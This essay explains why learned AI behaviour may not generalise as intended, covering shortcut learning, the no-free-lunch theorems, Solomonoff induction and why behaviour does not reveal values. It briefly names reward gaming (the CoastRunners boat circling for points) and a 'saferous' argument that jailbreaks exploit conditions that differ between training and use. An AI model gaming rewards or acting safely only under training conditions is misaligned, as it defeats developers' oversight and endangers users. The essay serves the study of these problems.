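# How inductive bias and the training environment limit the generalisation of learned AI behaviour

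## What generalisation and inductive bias mean

In machine learning, generalisation is how a system behaves on inputs that its training did not include, whether or not anyone wants that behaviour. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of training examples, so the examples alone cannot determine which rule a system applies to new inputs. Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to one rule rather than another when both fit the examples equally well. Philosophers argued about this problem long before computers existed, and it became a practical concern of AI safety because developers train modern systems instead of writing out their behaviour, then use them in situations the training never covered.

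### A cow on sand

The usual example is a program that detects cows. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes one for which every cow in the training and test pictures is in a grassy field. The rule "there is a cow-shaped animal" fits these pictures, but so does "the background is green", provided that the pictures without cows show no grass. The two rules give different answers for a cow on sand, and a detector that has learned the second one misses it.

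A hypothesis h is a candidate rule, here a function that labels a picture "cow" or "no cow". The loss ℓ(h, x) measures how badly h does on an example x, say 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The training distribution D is the probability distribution that training examples are drawn from. Training looks for a hypothesis with a low expected loss E[ℓ(h, x)], the average loss over examples x from D, which it estimates from the training sample. If D contains no cows on sand, both rules have an expected loss of zero. If one picture in ten thousand shows a cow on sand, the background rule has an expected loss of 0.0001, which noise in training can easily hide. Pictures of cows on sand are out of distribution, meaning that D produces them very rarely or never.

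Holding back some of the pictures for a test does not help, because the test pictures come from the same fields. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) showed this with a small example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position, and each rule would work equally well on a test set of the same kind. The network had learned position, so its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around.

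*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents the cow example as a thought experiment, with cows in pastures and camels in deserts. The famous photographs of cows on beaches come from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which reports the results of running three pictures through a commercial tagging service. The service labelled the cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and no animal.

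Three pictures are weak evidence, but the same paper also reports an experiment with automatic-camera images of wild animals. A classifier was trained on images from ten camera locations in the American Southwest, then tested on images taken at those locations on other days and at nine new locations in the same region. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced these rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new locations was still more than double. Lighting, camera angle and scenery all differ between locations, so the experiment measures the effect of an unfamiliar place, not of the background alone. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) makes a similar distinction for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. It treats backgrounds as a dominant source of misleading cues, but its examples include a jaguar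 that the model mistook for a cheetah while attending to the animal itself.

Larger models and more varied data have not solved the problem. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 questions about photographs in which a prominent feature suggests the wrong answer, such as an open umbrella on a sunny day when the question is about the weather. All fifteen vision-language models they tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, though the same models answered between 64% and 85% of ordinary questions correctly. The questions were drawn from GPT-4o's errors, so the selection explains that model's low score and probably lowered the others' scores too. On newly generated images with the same misleading features, the best model scored 51.45%. The models tested date from mid-2025, but *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in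 Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026) still treated the link between objects and their usual backgrounds as an important reason why such models report objects that are not in the picture.

More encouragingly, Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning one model on images with misleading features raised its accuracy on features it had not seen in fine-tuning from 35.2% to 78.4%. However, its overall performance fell by about 14%, which suggests that the shortcuts had helped it on ordinary images.

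### Why examples are not enough

David Hume described the underlying problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). People who have eaten nourishing bread expect the next loaf to nourish them, which assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, sets out Hume's argument that no reasoning can support this principle of uniformity. Pure logic can't support it because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction, and experience can't because any argument from past experience to the future already assumes the principle. Hume concluded that we expect the future to resemble the past because of custom, not reason.

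The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that even granting uniformity does not tell anyone what to expect. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green and examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so "all emeralds are grue" fits the observations exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But the two hypotheses predict different colours for an emerald first examined after t. Both project a regularity from the past, and the observations do not settle which regularity to project.

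Whether a colour word needs a date in its definition depends on which words one starts with, which weakens the natural objection that "grue" is an artificial word with a date hidden in it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, one can define "bleen" as the mirror image of "grue" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green), and someone who grew up with those two words would need a date to define "green". Goodman's own answer was entrenchment: when two hypotheses have the same track record, we should prefer the one whose words people have projected more often in the past, and people have projected "green" far more often than "grue". This describes human practice well but gives less help with a newly made neural network, which has no earlier projections to draw on.

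The same symmetry appears in the encoding of data. The textbook section *Limitations* takes three yes/no variables x, y and z and recodes them as a, b and c, where a is true when an odd number of x, y and z are true, b when exactly one of x and y is true, and c when exactly one of y and z is true. Either set of variables describes every case completely. The rule "a is true" is trivial when written with a, b and c, but needs a large decision tree when written with x, y and z. The reverse also happens, since the rule "an odd number of a, b and c are true" looks complicated but is equivalent to "y is true". A learner that looks for simple rules will therefore look for different rules depending on how the data is encoded.

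In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell applied the philosophical point to programs, arguing that a learner without bias cannot go beyond its examples. A 1995 survey by Gordon and desJardins quotes his definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. A small example shows why bias is needed. Three yes/no features give 8 possible inputs, and hence 2⁸ = 256 possible rules that assign yes or no to each input. If the learner has seen the right answers for five inputs, eight of the 256 rules agree with all five. For each of the three remaining inputs, four of those eight rules give yes and four give no. Further examples rule out more of the rules, but those left still split evenly on every unseen input, so the unbiased learner can only return the answers it has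 already seen, like a lookup table.

Learning is impossible without bias in this sense, so the term is not a criticism. The no-free-lunch theorems give Mitchell's point a general mathematical form. In practice, how well a learner generalises depends on whether its bias suits the conditions it has to work in.

### Where a neural network gets its bias

A neural network computes its output from its input through a large number of adjustable weights. Many separate decisions contribute to its inductive bias, which nobody writes down in one place. A detector with only two weights is enough to show how several of these decisions affect the bias.

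Let s be +1 for an animal with a cow's shape and −1 for one with a camel's. Let g be +2 for a grassy background and −2 for sand; these values are twice as large because the background fills most of the picture. The detector computes w₁s + w₂g, and training pushes this number towards +1 for cows and −1 for camels. In the training pictures every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. The detector labels a picture "cow" when its output is positive, and its output for a cow on sand is w₁ − 2w₂.

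| How training proceeds | Final weights (w₁, w₂) | Output for a cow on sand |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.6 |
| Equal steps for both weights, from zero | (0.33, 0.33) | −0.33 |
| Gradient descent from (1, 0) | (1, 0) | +1 |
| A very slight penalty on the sum of the absolute weights | (0, 0.5) | −1 |

The first two rows differ only in the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, so the weight on the larger cue grows twice as fast. An optimiser that moves both weights by equal steps ends with different weights. The third row changes the initialisation, the values from which training starts. Starting from (1, 0), the detector makes no errors on the training pictures, so its weights don't change and it continues to rely on shape. The last row adds regularisation,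 a penalty that discourages some weight settings. Among the settings that fit the training pictures, this penalty is lowest for the one that puts all the weight on the background. All four detectors fit the same pictures, and one of them recognises the cow on the beach.

Architecture, the way a network's parts connect, determines which rules the network can represent and which it can learn easily. The network that sorted stars and moons by position was fully connected, with separate weights for every pixel. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network would have ruled out that shortcut by design, because it applies the same small filters everywhere in the image. Animals have an architecture too. Geirhos and colleagues also repeat a colleague's story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which rats see poorly, but were actually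 smelling the paint.

The order of the data can also matter. Suppose the two-weight detector learns first from close-cropped animals, for which g is 0, and then from the full pictures. Its weights end at (1, 0). If the order is reversed and training doesn't return to the full pictures, the weights end at (1, 0.4), and the output for the cow on sand is +0.2 instead of +1. In a model this small, repeated passes through all the pictures would erase the difference. That isn't guaranteed in deep networks, because early examples can affect all later learning, and developers often train the largest models on most of their data only once.

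In fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained network further on new examples, and the pretrained model itself becomes a source of bias. It has the same role as the starting point (1, 0), except that its weights encode a great deal of earlier learning. Goodman's entrenchment does have a rough counterpart here, because a model trained on a large body of human writing starts fine-tuning with "green" well established as an ordinary word and "grue" as a term from philosophy.

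### How a language model is made

A large language model, the kind behind today's chatbots, usually goes through three stages of training. In pretraining it learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text, and the loss is high when it gives the actual next token a low probability. In supervised fine-tuning it learns from a much smaller set of written examples of how an assistant should respond, and the loss is again high when it gives the example responses a low probability. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right, or from a second model trained to imitate human judgements of quality. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that all three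 stages fit the scheme of the cow detector, since each has a loss, a distribution of examples and a search through the weights of a network. The distribution and the loss change from stage to stage, but the weights carry over, so each stage inherits its starting point, and with it much of its inductive bias, from the one before.

### Predictions, abilities and values

The cow detector only makes predictions, and we can check whether each one is right by looking at the field. Systems that act also have abilities and values. An ability lets a system bring about some result under varied conditions. Values are the standards that guide its choices, and they are easiest to see when two of them conflict. A system's predictions, abilities and values can generalise differently, even when they come from the same training.

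Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's case of a self-driving car helps to separate them. Engineers train a network to imitate human drivers, many of whom roll slowly through stop signs where the law requires a full stop. On a road it has never seen, the network may correctly predict what a human would do at the sign and handle the car perfectly, but it will still roll through. Whether to stop on an empty road is a question of priority between the law and the driver's time. Neither better prediction of human drivers nor better steering corrects that priority. Conversely, a car could always try to stop but slide through the junction because it cannot handle ice.

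An average score can hide the difference. The same paper compares two driving models, one slightly better at matching human trajectories on wide, ordinary roads and the other much better at avoiding rare hazards. Because hazards are rare, the first model can have a lower imitation loss even though it is far more dangerous.

Predictions, abilities and values are harder to tell apart in language models, because all three come out as text. A model trained on a great deal of moral philosophy can state accurately what an honest adviser would do in a difficult case, but this shows only that it can predict what honest advisers do. Evidence about the model's own values comes only from situations where it has to give advice itself and being honest means giving up something that its training rewarded.

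## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The unbiased learner with three yes/no features could not generalise beyond its five examples, because the rules that still fitted split evenly on every input it had not seen. The same happens with any finite number of inputs and outputs. The core result of the no-free-lunch theorems is that no learner beats chance on unseen cases when all possible target functions (the rules that could be behind the examples) count equally. The simplest version takes a few lines to prove. Researchers have argued since the 1990s about what the result means for real learning systems, and much of the argument is about the assumption that all target functions count equally.

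### The counting argument

Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and a learner has seen the right output for m of the inputs. The theorem, as stated in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026), is that exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions agree with everything the learner has seen, and that for any unseen input, each possible output comes from exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those functions.

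The proof only requires counting. A function that fits the observations must match them at the m observed inputs but can take any of k values at each of the other n − m inputs, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit. If we fix the output at one unseen input, n − m − 1 inputs remain free, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions have that output. This number is the same whichever output we fix, so each possible output occurs in 1/k of the functions that fit.

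Whatever the learner answers at the unseen input, it is right for one in k of the functions that could have produced its data. The data can't help it choose among these functions, since they all produce the same data. This holds whether the learner fits its examples perfectly or ignores them. The count involves no probabilities, so to conclude that the learner does no better than chance, one also has to assume that all the functions are equally likely.

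Ebtekar and colleagues give an example in which n and k are both 19, so that inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. The learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions (19¹⁶) fit these three observations. They split evenly among the nineteen possible answers for the input 0, with about 15 quintillion (19¹⁵) giving each answer.

Most people would guess f(x) = x and answer 0. The cubic f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits if we work modulo 19, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 19. At x = 4 the cubic equals −15, which is 4 more than −19, so the remainder is 4. At x = 0 it equals 9.

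A statistician might object that cubics are too flexible. There are 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less in this arithmetic, enough to overfit, which means fitting the examples but doing much worse on new cases. Nineteen of them fit the three observations, and each gives a different answer at 0. There are only 361 straight lines, and f(x) = x is the only one that fits. Learning theory supports choosing from a small class like this, because a rule from a small class probably does about as well on new cases as on the examples.

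However, the cubic also belongs to a small class. There are also 361 polynomials of the form x³ − 4x² plus a straight line, and our cubic is the only one that fits. This class looks rigged because someone built it after seeing the data, but formally the two classes are symmetric. If the truth is f(x) = x, the straight lines do well and the rigged class does badly, and if the truth is the cubic, the reverse happens. A low degree is also not a reliable sign of a sensible rule. "Round down to the nearest ten" is easy to state, but low-degree polynomials fit it very poorly.

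Testing doesn't break the symmetry either. If a researcher randomly picks functions that fit the training data until one is also correct on two more inputs, its answers on the other fourteen are as random as before.

### Wolpert's theorems

In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), Wolpert proved a more general result, in which both the learner and the relation between inputs and outputs can involve chance. Schaffer had published a version as a "conservation law" for generalisation in 1994, citing Wolpert's earlier work. Wolpert measured error only on inputs outside the training set, because otherwise a learner could score well by memorising.

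His best-known example concerns cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms by training each on part of the data and keeping the one that makes the fewest errors on the rest. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one that makes the most errors. Averaged over all possible targets, the two methods do equally well on unseen inputs.

A small example makes the claim easier to believe. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, imagine someone who guesses each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories. We can compare a person who always guesses a repeat of the previous day with one who always guesses the opposite. Both guess "tasty" on the first day.

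| Actual history | Mistakes when guessing a repeat | Mistakes when guessing the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

Each person guesses everything right in one history and everything wrong in another, makes one mistake in three histories, and makes two mistakes in the remaining three. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the same is true of all 128 possible ways of guessing, which differ only in the histories they predict well.

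The result holds when each answer is scored only as right or wrong, but it need not hold for other measures of error. *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert's companion paper, discusses differences that can then arise. In the example with 19 outputs, suppose that the penalty is the square of the distance from the right answer. The average penalty is 30 for always guessing 9 and 111 for always guessing 0, even though each guess is right equally often. Guessing 9 does better because it is in the middle of the range, and neither method uses the data.

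People often cite these results together with a later theorem about optimization. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) considered algorithms that search for an input where some function has a high value, as an engineer might search for the best wing shape. They showed that any advantage a search algorithm has on one class of problems is offset by its performance on the rest. These algorithms don't have to generalise from labelled examples to new ones, so the 1996 theorem is the one that bears on generalisation. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that the two results still have a similar structure, because ignoring inputs from the training set in learning corresponds to ignoring points already visited in search.

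### Why past success does not settle the matter

A natural response to these theorems is that we can learn from experience which biases work. Simple rules and neural networks have succeeded on thousands of earlier problems, so it seems reasonable to expect them to succeed on the next one.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument also applies to a learner that faces a series of problems, even if it finds out the complete target function of each one before moving on. If every possible function has a number, the series is itself a function from a problem's position in the series to the number of its target. After solving the first m problems, the learner has seen m values of this larger function. By the same theorem, every possible target for the next problem appears equally often among all the series that fit those values. For example, three yes/no features allow 256 possible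 targets, and after a thousand solved problems all 256 are still equally common among the continuations.

The no-free-lunch theorems put Hume's circle in mathematical form. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues similarly that, in modelling generally, someone has to choose even the procedure for checking whether a formal framework suits a problem.

Evolution began with microbes that probably knew very little and produced animals that learn well, which appears to contradict the no-free-lunch theorems. Ebtekar and colleagues test this with a toy model. In an infinite population, each creature's genes fix a function whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. Each day brings one input x, and only the creatures that output x survive. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, so every survivor answers those three correctly. If the original population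 contained all functions in equal proportions, one survivor in nineteen answers a new input correctly on the fourth day. This is the rate expected by chance, so the first three days of selection did not improve the population's performance on new inputs.

The result changes if some functions were more common than others in the first population. Real molecules form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones, so chemistry would supply a bias towards functions that a simple circuit can compute, and selection would strengthen it. Many of the survivors after three days would compute f(x) = x, and these would survive the fourth day as well.

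If we assume that future problems resemble past ones, a thousand past successes are excellent evidence about which methods to use. The theorem shows only that those successes cannot justify that assumption.

### Is the uniform average the right one?

The most common criticism is that counting all functions equally assumes the conclusion. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who described the uniform distribution as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". If the output at each unseen input is a fair coin toss, independent of everything observed, no method can predict it.

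Wolpert answered that a different distribution might favour one algorithm, but another would favour its rival just as much, so the algorithms are still equal when averaged over all distributions. He concluded that anyone who uses an algorithm has to show that the real distribution suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this argument only replaces a uniform average over learning problems with one over distributions, which needs justifying just as much. They also doubt that it makes sense to say the universe has an objective probability distribution over learning problems. In their view, the burden was on Wolpert to justify the uniform distribution.

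They replace his claim with a weaker one that needs no averaging. For any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly while another algorithm does well. The other algorithm can be one that always gives the answers that happen to be correct in that situation. The weaker claim rules out a universal learner without implying that all learners are equally good. I think it is safer to use in discussions of AI, because it doesn't require treating the universe as the result of a random draw.

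Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use evidence about real data to argue against the uniform average. They measure the Kolmogorov complexity of data, which is the length of the shortest program in a fixed language that produces it. Almost all possible data have no program much shorter than themselves. For example, at most about one string of bits in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. Almost all the datasets in a uniform average are therefore noise.

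Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress real labels, to show that they differ from random ones. Listing the labels of pictures in ten equally common categories takes about 3.3 bits per picture. If a network gives the right label a probability of one half, a code based on its predictions needs only one bit. The compressed file must also include a description of the network, whose size doesn't grow with the dataset. The total was far smaller than the plain list for standard image collections and for most of the tabular datasets they tried, which is practically impossible for random labels.

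They also found that networks have a matching bias toward simple patterns. A convolutional network, which is designed for images, could learn from tables on subjects such as airline delays when the researchers turned each column into a pixel. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned exponentially lower probability to number sequences as the shortest formula for them grew longer. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random weights produced repetitive sequences far more often than would be expected by chance.

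Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in debates about how to build models. Their account is a persuasive explanation of why one kind of network succeeds on so many tasks, but it doesn't refute the theorem, and Wolpert never claimed that algorithms perform equally well in practice. Ebtekar and colleagues accept the evidence but ask what the simplicity is relative to, and why we should expect it to continue. The meta-learning theorem also applies to any argument based on the datasets examined so far.

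Compressibility also does not solve the cow detector's problem. "The background is green" compresses the labels of the training pictures as well as "there is a cow-shaped animal" does, and may well be the shorter rule.

### Algorithms that take a model as input

The no-free-lunch theorems treat a learning algorithm as a function from data to conclusions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald begin their defence of machine learning by pointing out that many standard methods also need a second input, a model, which is a set of candidate rules that the user chooses. The model contains the assumptions about the problem, and one can ask how well the method does relative to that model.

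Empirical risk minimisation, for instance, picks the rule in the model that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the chosen rule's expected error exceeds that of the best rule in the model by at most √(ln F / 2n), where F is the number of rules and n here is the number of examples. With a million rules and 10,000 examples, that is 2.6 percentage points. The opposite method picks the rule with the most training errors, and its expected error is within the same bound of the worst rule's. This gives a good reason to prefer minimising errors to maximising them, whatever the distribution.

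This seems to contradict Wolpert's result that the two methods perform equally well on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve the conflict by pointing out that when all targets count equally, as in Wolpert's average, and the guarantee is tight, the best and worst rules in the model both have an expected error close to one half. It then makes no difference which of them a method approaches. The guarantee still holds, but no rule in the model can be expected to do much better than chance.

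The defence has two limits that matter for modern AI. First, the guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, so it does not cover a cow on sand if the training distribution has none. Second, somebody still has to justify the model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, and say that the question soon leads beyond machine learning, back to the general problem of induction.

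Deep learning adds a difficulty, discussed in an appendix. A large neural network can represent practically any function, so the set of all its possible settings builds in almost no assumptions. As with the two-weight detector, the effective bias comes from how training moves through those settings, so the developers have no short list of candidate rules to defend.

### Solomonoff induction

Could a learner avoid choosing a model by considering every computable rule at once? Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to do this in 1964. Imagine a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it a program written by tossing a coin for each bit. The Solomonoff probability of a string x is the chance that the output begins with x. *Algorithmic Information Theory* gives the formula

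M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Every program that fits the data keeps some weight, and each extra bit of length halves it. To predict the next bit, one compares the total weight of the programs that continue with 0 and those that continue with 1.

The method has a guaranteed limit on its regret, which is how much more loss it incurs than a rival predictor. The loss here is log loss, which is also used in pretraining language models and is high when a predictor gave the actual outcome a low probability. If a rival has a weight of one in a thousand in the mixture, the mixture gives any data at least a thousandth of the probability that the rival gives, so its total loss is at most log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, higher. For a rival with a 100-bit program, the limit is about 100 bits, which averages to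 about 0.0001 bits per prediction over a million predictions.

The obvious objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language. A language with a one-word command for our cubic and no convenient way to write f(x) = x would reverse the preference between them, just as Goodman's "grue" is simpler than "green" in a language that treats "grue" as basic. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any preference can be described as a preference for simplicity, because one can always design a code that gives the favoured objects the shortest names.

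The traditional reply is that the choice of programming language matters less as data accumulate. A fixed-length interpreter lets one language run programs written in another, so the lengths of the shortest programs in the two languages never differ by more than a constant. Sven Neth considers this reply in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) but concludes that Solomonoff's method still fails to supply a universal starting point. The constant can be larger than the whole dataset, and for sequences of any given length, one can get any predictions one likes by choosing a suitable language. The other half of Neth's dilemma is that no computer can calculate the Solomonoff probabilities, so no scientist or AI system could use them. In *Solomonoff induction* (2026), Sterkenburg also holds that there is no universal prior, and questions whether the method provides a foundation for Occam's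 razor.

Ebtekar and colleagues give up on finding an absolute standard of simplicity. They instead measure how accessible something is from an "information vantage point", meaning all the information a particular observer already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can retrieve it with a short command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the title. In their version of Solomonoff induction, programs can use all of this information. It includes every programming language the observer has, each available through a short pointer, so choosing the wrong language at the start adds little to a program's length.

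Their main theorem shows that this informed predictor's regret, the amount by which its total log loss exceeds a rival's, is at most the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the observer lacks, plus a small constant. A program with next year's football results written into it would easily beat the informed predictor, but nobody can write that program today. A second theorem shows that a short program, even one that uses random numbers, cannot be expected to create such information from nothing.

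For the numbers from 0 to 18, it is easy to write a method that settles on f(x) = x after seeing only that 4 goes to 4. But to settle on the cubic at that point, a method would need extra information equivalent to the next two examples.

This is a modest answer to the meta-learning theorem. It guarantees that nothing the observer could have used instead would have done much better, but not that the predictions will be right. The guarantee also applies only to log loss. If a predictor must choose 0 or 1 each time, there are sequences on which Solomonoff's method is wrong at every step, while "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. The method is also impossible to compute. Ebtekar and colleagues treat it as an ideal against which to compare real systems, and say there is only preliminary evidence that neural networks approximate it.

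### What follows for AI

All sides agree that a system which generalises must have some bias that its data did not supply. More data, more computing power or an automatic search for better architectures can change that bias or make it matter less on familiar cases, but cannot remove the need for it. This rules out some popular explanations of deep learning, such as the claim that neural networks work because they can approximate any function. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that histograms can do that too.

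The theorems do not rule out general intelligence. They show that no learner can beat chance on average over all functions, but nearly all of those functions are noise that nobody needs to predict. A system could handle every problem people care about and still do no better than chance on that average. Whether one bias can suit such a wide range of problems depends on how much structure the problems share, and Goldblum and colleagues' results suggest that they share a good deal.

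The theorem does not imply that generalisation must fail. If the true function is f(x) = x, a learner that guesses it after the three observations is right on all sixteen remaining inputs. The theorem gives no reason to expect either success or failure in a particular case.

When a system generalises badly, the algorithm may be at fault, or it may lack the information it needs. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells water birds from land birds by the water in the background. If an ideal predictor with the same information would avoid this mistake, a better algorithm might avoid it too. Otherwise, the algorithm is not at fault, and the developers have to supply whatever knowledge makes the right answer seem obvious to them.

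The same authors adapt Goodman's puzzle to AI safety. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training but stops holding in use, and call a response "saferous" if it is safe and E holds, or if it is dangerous and E does not hold. Every safe response in training is also saferous, so training for safety and training for saferousness are the same procedure. Many of the tricks that get unsafe responses from safety-trained language models can be seen as making such a condition fail. To argue that a model has learned to be safe, developers need either examples in which E fails or some reason to think that training favours the safe rule over the saferous one.

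## Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

The no-free-lunch theorems are about unseen cases, so a learner that had already seen every case would have nothing left to guess. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proves that knowing exactly what a person would do in every possible situation is not enough to determine what the person wants. It also shows that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem.

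The theorem concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a high total. With the inverse method, an AI system might learn what people want by watching them, which is attractive because rewards that developers write by hand often go wrong. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, a system trained on such a reward never finished the course, because it could score more by driving in circles and crashing.

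### Planners and rewards

People often fail to do what is best by their own standards, so a reward function alone does not predict their behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore add a planner, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π = p(R). The policy specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner covers everything that affects how the person turns goals into actions, including skill, forgetfulness and bias. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if the planner produces that policy from that reward function.

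Suppose a canteen offers Anna an apple or a slice of cake every day, and she always takes the cake. The following four pairs are compatible with her choices.

| Reading | Planner | Reward for apple | Reward for cake | Better food for Anna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Takes the food with the higher reward | 0 | 1 | Cake |
| Fully anti-rational | Takes the food with the lower reward | 0 | −1 | Apple |
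| Indifferent | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Weak-willed | Takes the sweeter food whatever the rewards are | 1 | 0 | Apple |

All four explanations predict that Anna will take the cake tomorrow, so watching more of her lunches cannot distinguish between them. But they imply different things about what a helpful assistant should bring her.

The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner is compatible with both. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. The policy can include everything Anna says as well as what she eats. If she says she regrets the cake, that is another action a planner can produce whatever her rewards are. Mindermann and Armstrong see this as an instance of Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

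The practical consequence is regret, meaning how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy would. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, and one food is worth 1 to Anna and the other −1, bringing the wrong one gives a regret of 2, the largest possible. An assistant that always brings cake or always brings apples risks that regret, while one that tosses a coin has an average regret of 1. More generally, Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that whatever an agent does, its regret is at least half the maximum for some reward function. Anna's behaviour is compatible with every reward function, so the assistant cannot rule that one out.

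An assistant could reasonably ignore this worst case if the bad reward functions were very unlikely, but to judge them unlikely it needs a reason to favour some pairs over others. The reason usually proposed is simplicity.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

In ordinary prediction, a simplicity bias favours one of several rules that make different predictions about future cases. If that rule is wrong, later observations reveal the error. But all the pairs compatible with Anna's policy make the same predictions, so no later observation can reveal that the simplest pair is wrong.

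Choosing the simplest compatible pair of planner and reward function would probably give the wrong one. Suppose the shortest program for all of Anna's behaviour is a million bits long. Adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns any compatible pair into such a program. If that instruction takes 100 bits, no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits.

Three pairs come very close to this limit. The indifferent reading uses the behaviour program as the planner and sets every reward to zero. The fully rational reading puts the behaviour program inside the reward function, which gives 1 to whatever Anna does and 0 to everything else, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The fully anti-rational reading negates that reward function, and its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. If each construction adds 100 bits,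 none of the three pairs is longer than 1,000,100 bits, which is within 200 bits of the minimum. Researchers call such pairs degenerate because they fit Anna's behaviour perfectly but give no information about which of her choices were mistakes.

A second result is more troubling. If we reverse the sign of every reward in a compatible pair of planner and reward function, and change the planner so that it reverses the signs back, the new pair produces the same behaviour and is only slightly longer to describe. So even if a simplicity bias somehow led to a correct account of Anna's wishes and weaknesses, it would give much the same weight to an account on which she wants the opposite. An assistant that weighted the two accounts equally would calculate an expected reward of zero for every action.

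Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that a sensible account of a person is much longer than the degenerate ones. It has to specify the strength of each bias, which can vary in intricate ways. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account also has to specify which choices count as mistakes, and people's judgements about that vary between cultures and even with the order of survey questions. This claim about length is a conjecture, and the result about reversed signs does not depend on it. Proving it would first require defining a sensible account, which would solve most of the original problem.

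Both results depend on the choice of language, as does any claim about program length. They hold in any language where operations such as reversing a sign need only a short program, which is a mild condition.

Other measures of simplicity also fail to rule out the wrong answers. Mindermann and Armstrong show that counting running time as well as length does not exclude the degenerate pairs, provided that planners can read the code of the reward function. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help, because one of the two is trivial in each degenerate pair. Requiring the two to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs but still allows mixtures, such as one that treats Anna as indifferent on some days and fully rational on the others.

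### The older ambiguity of rewards

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and still found that many reward functions could explain it. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms its alternatives by the widest margin.

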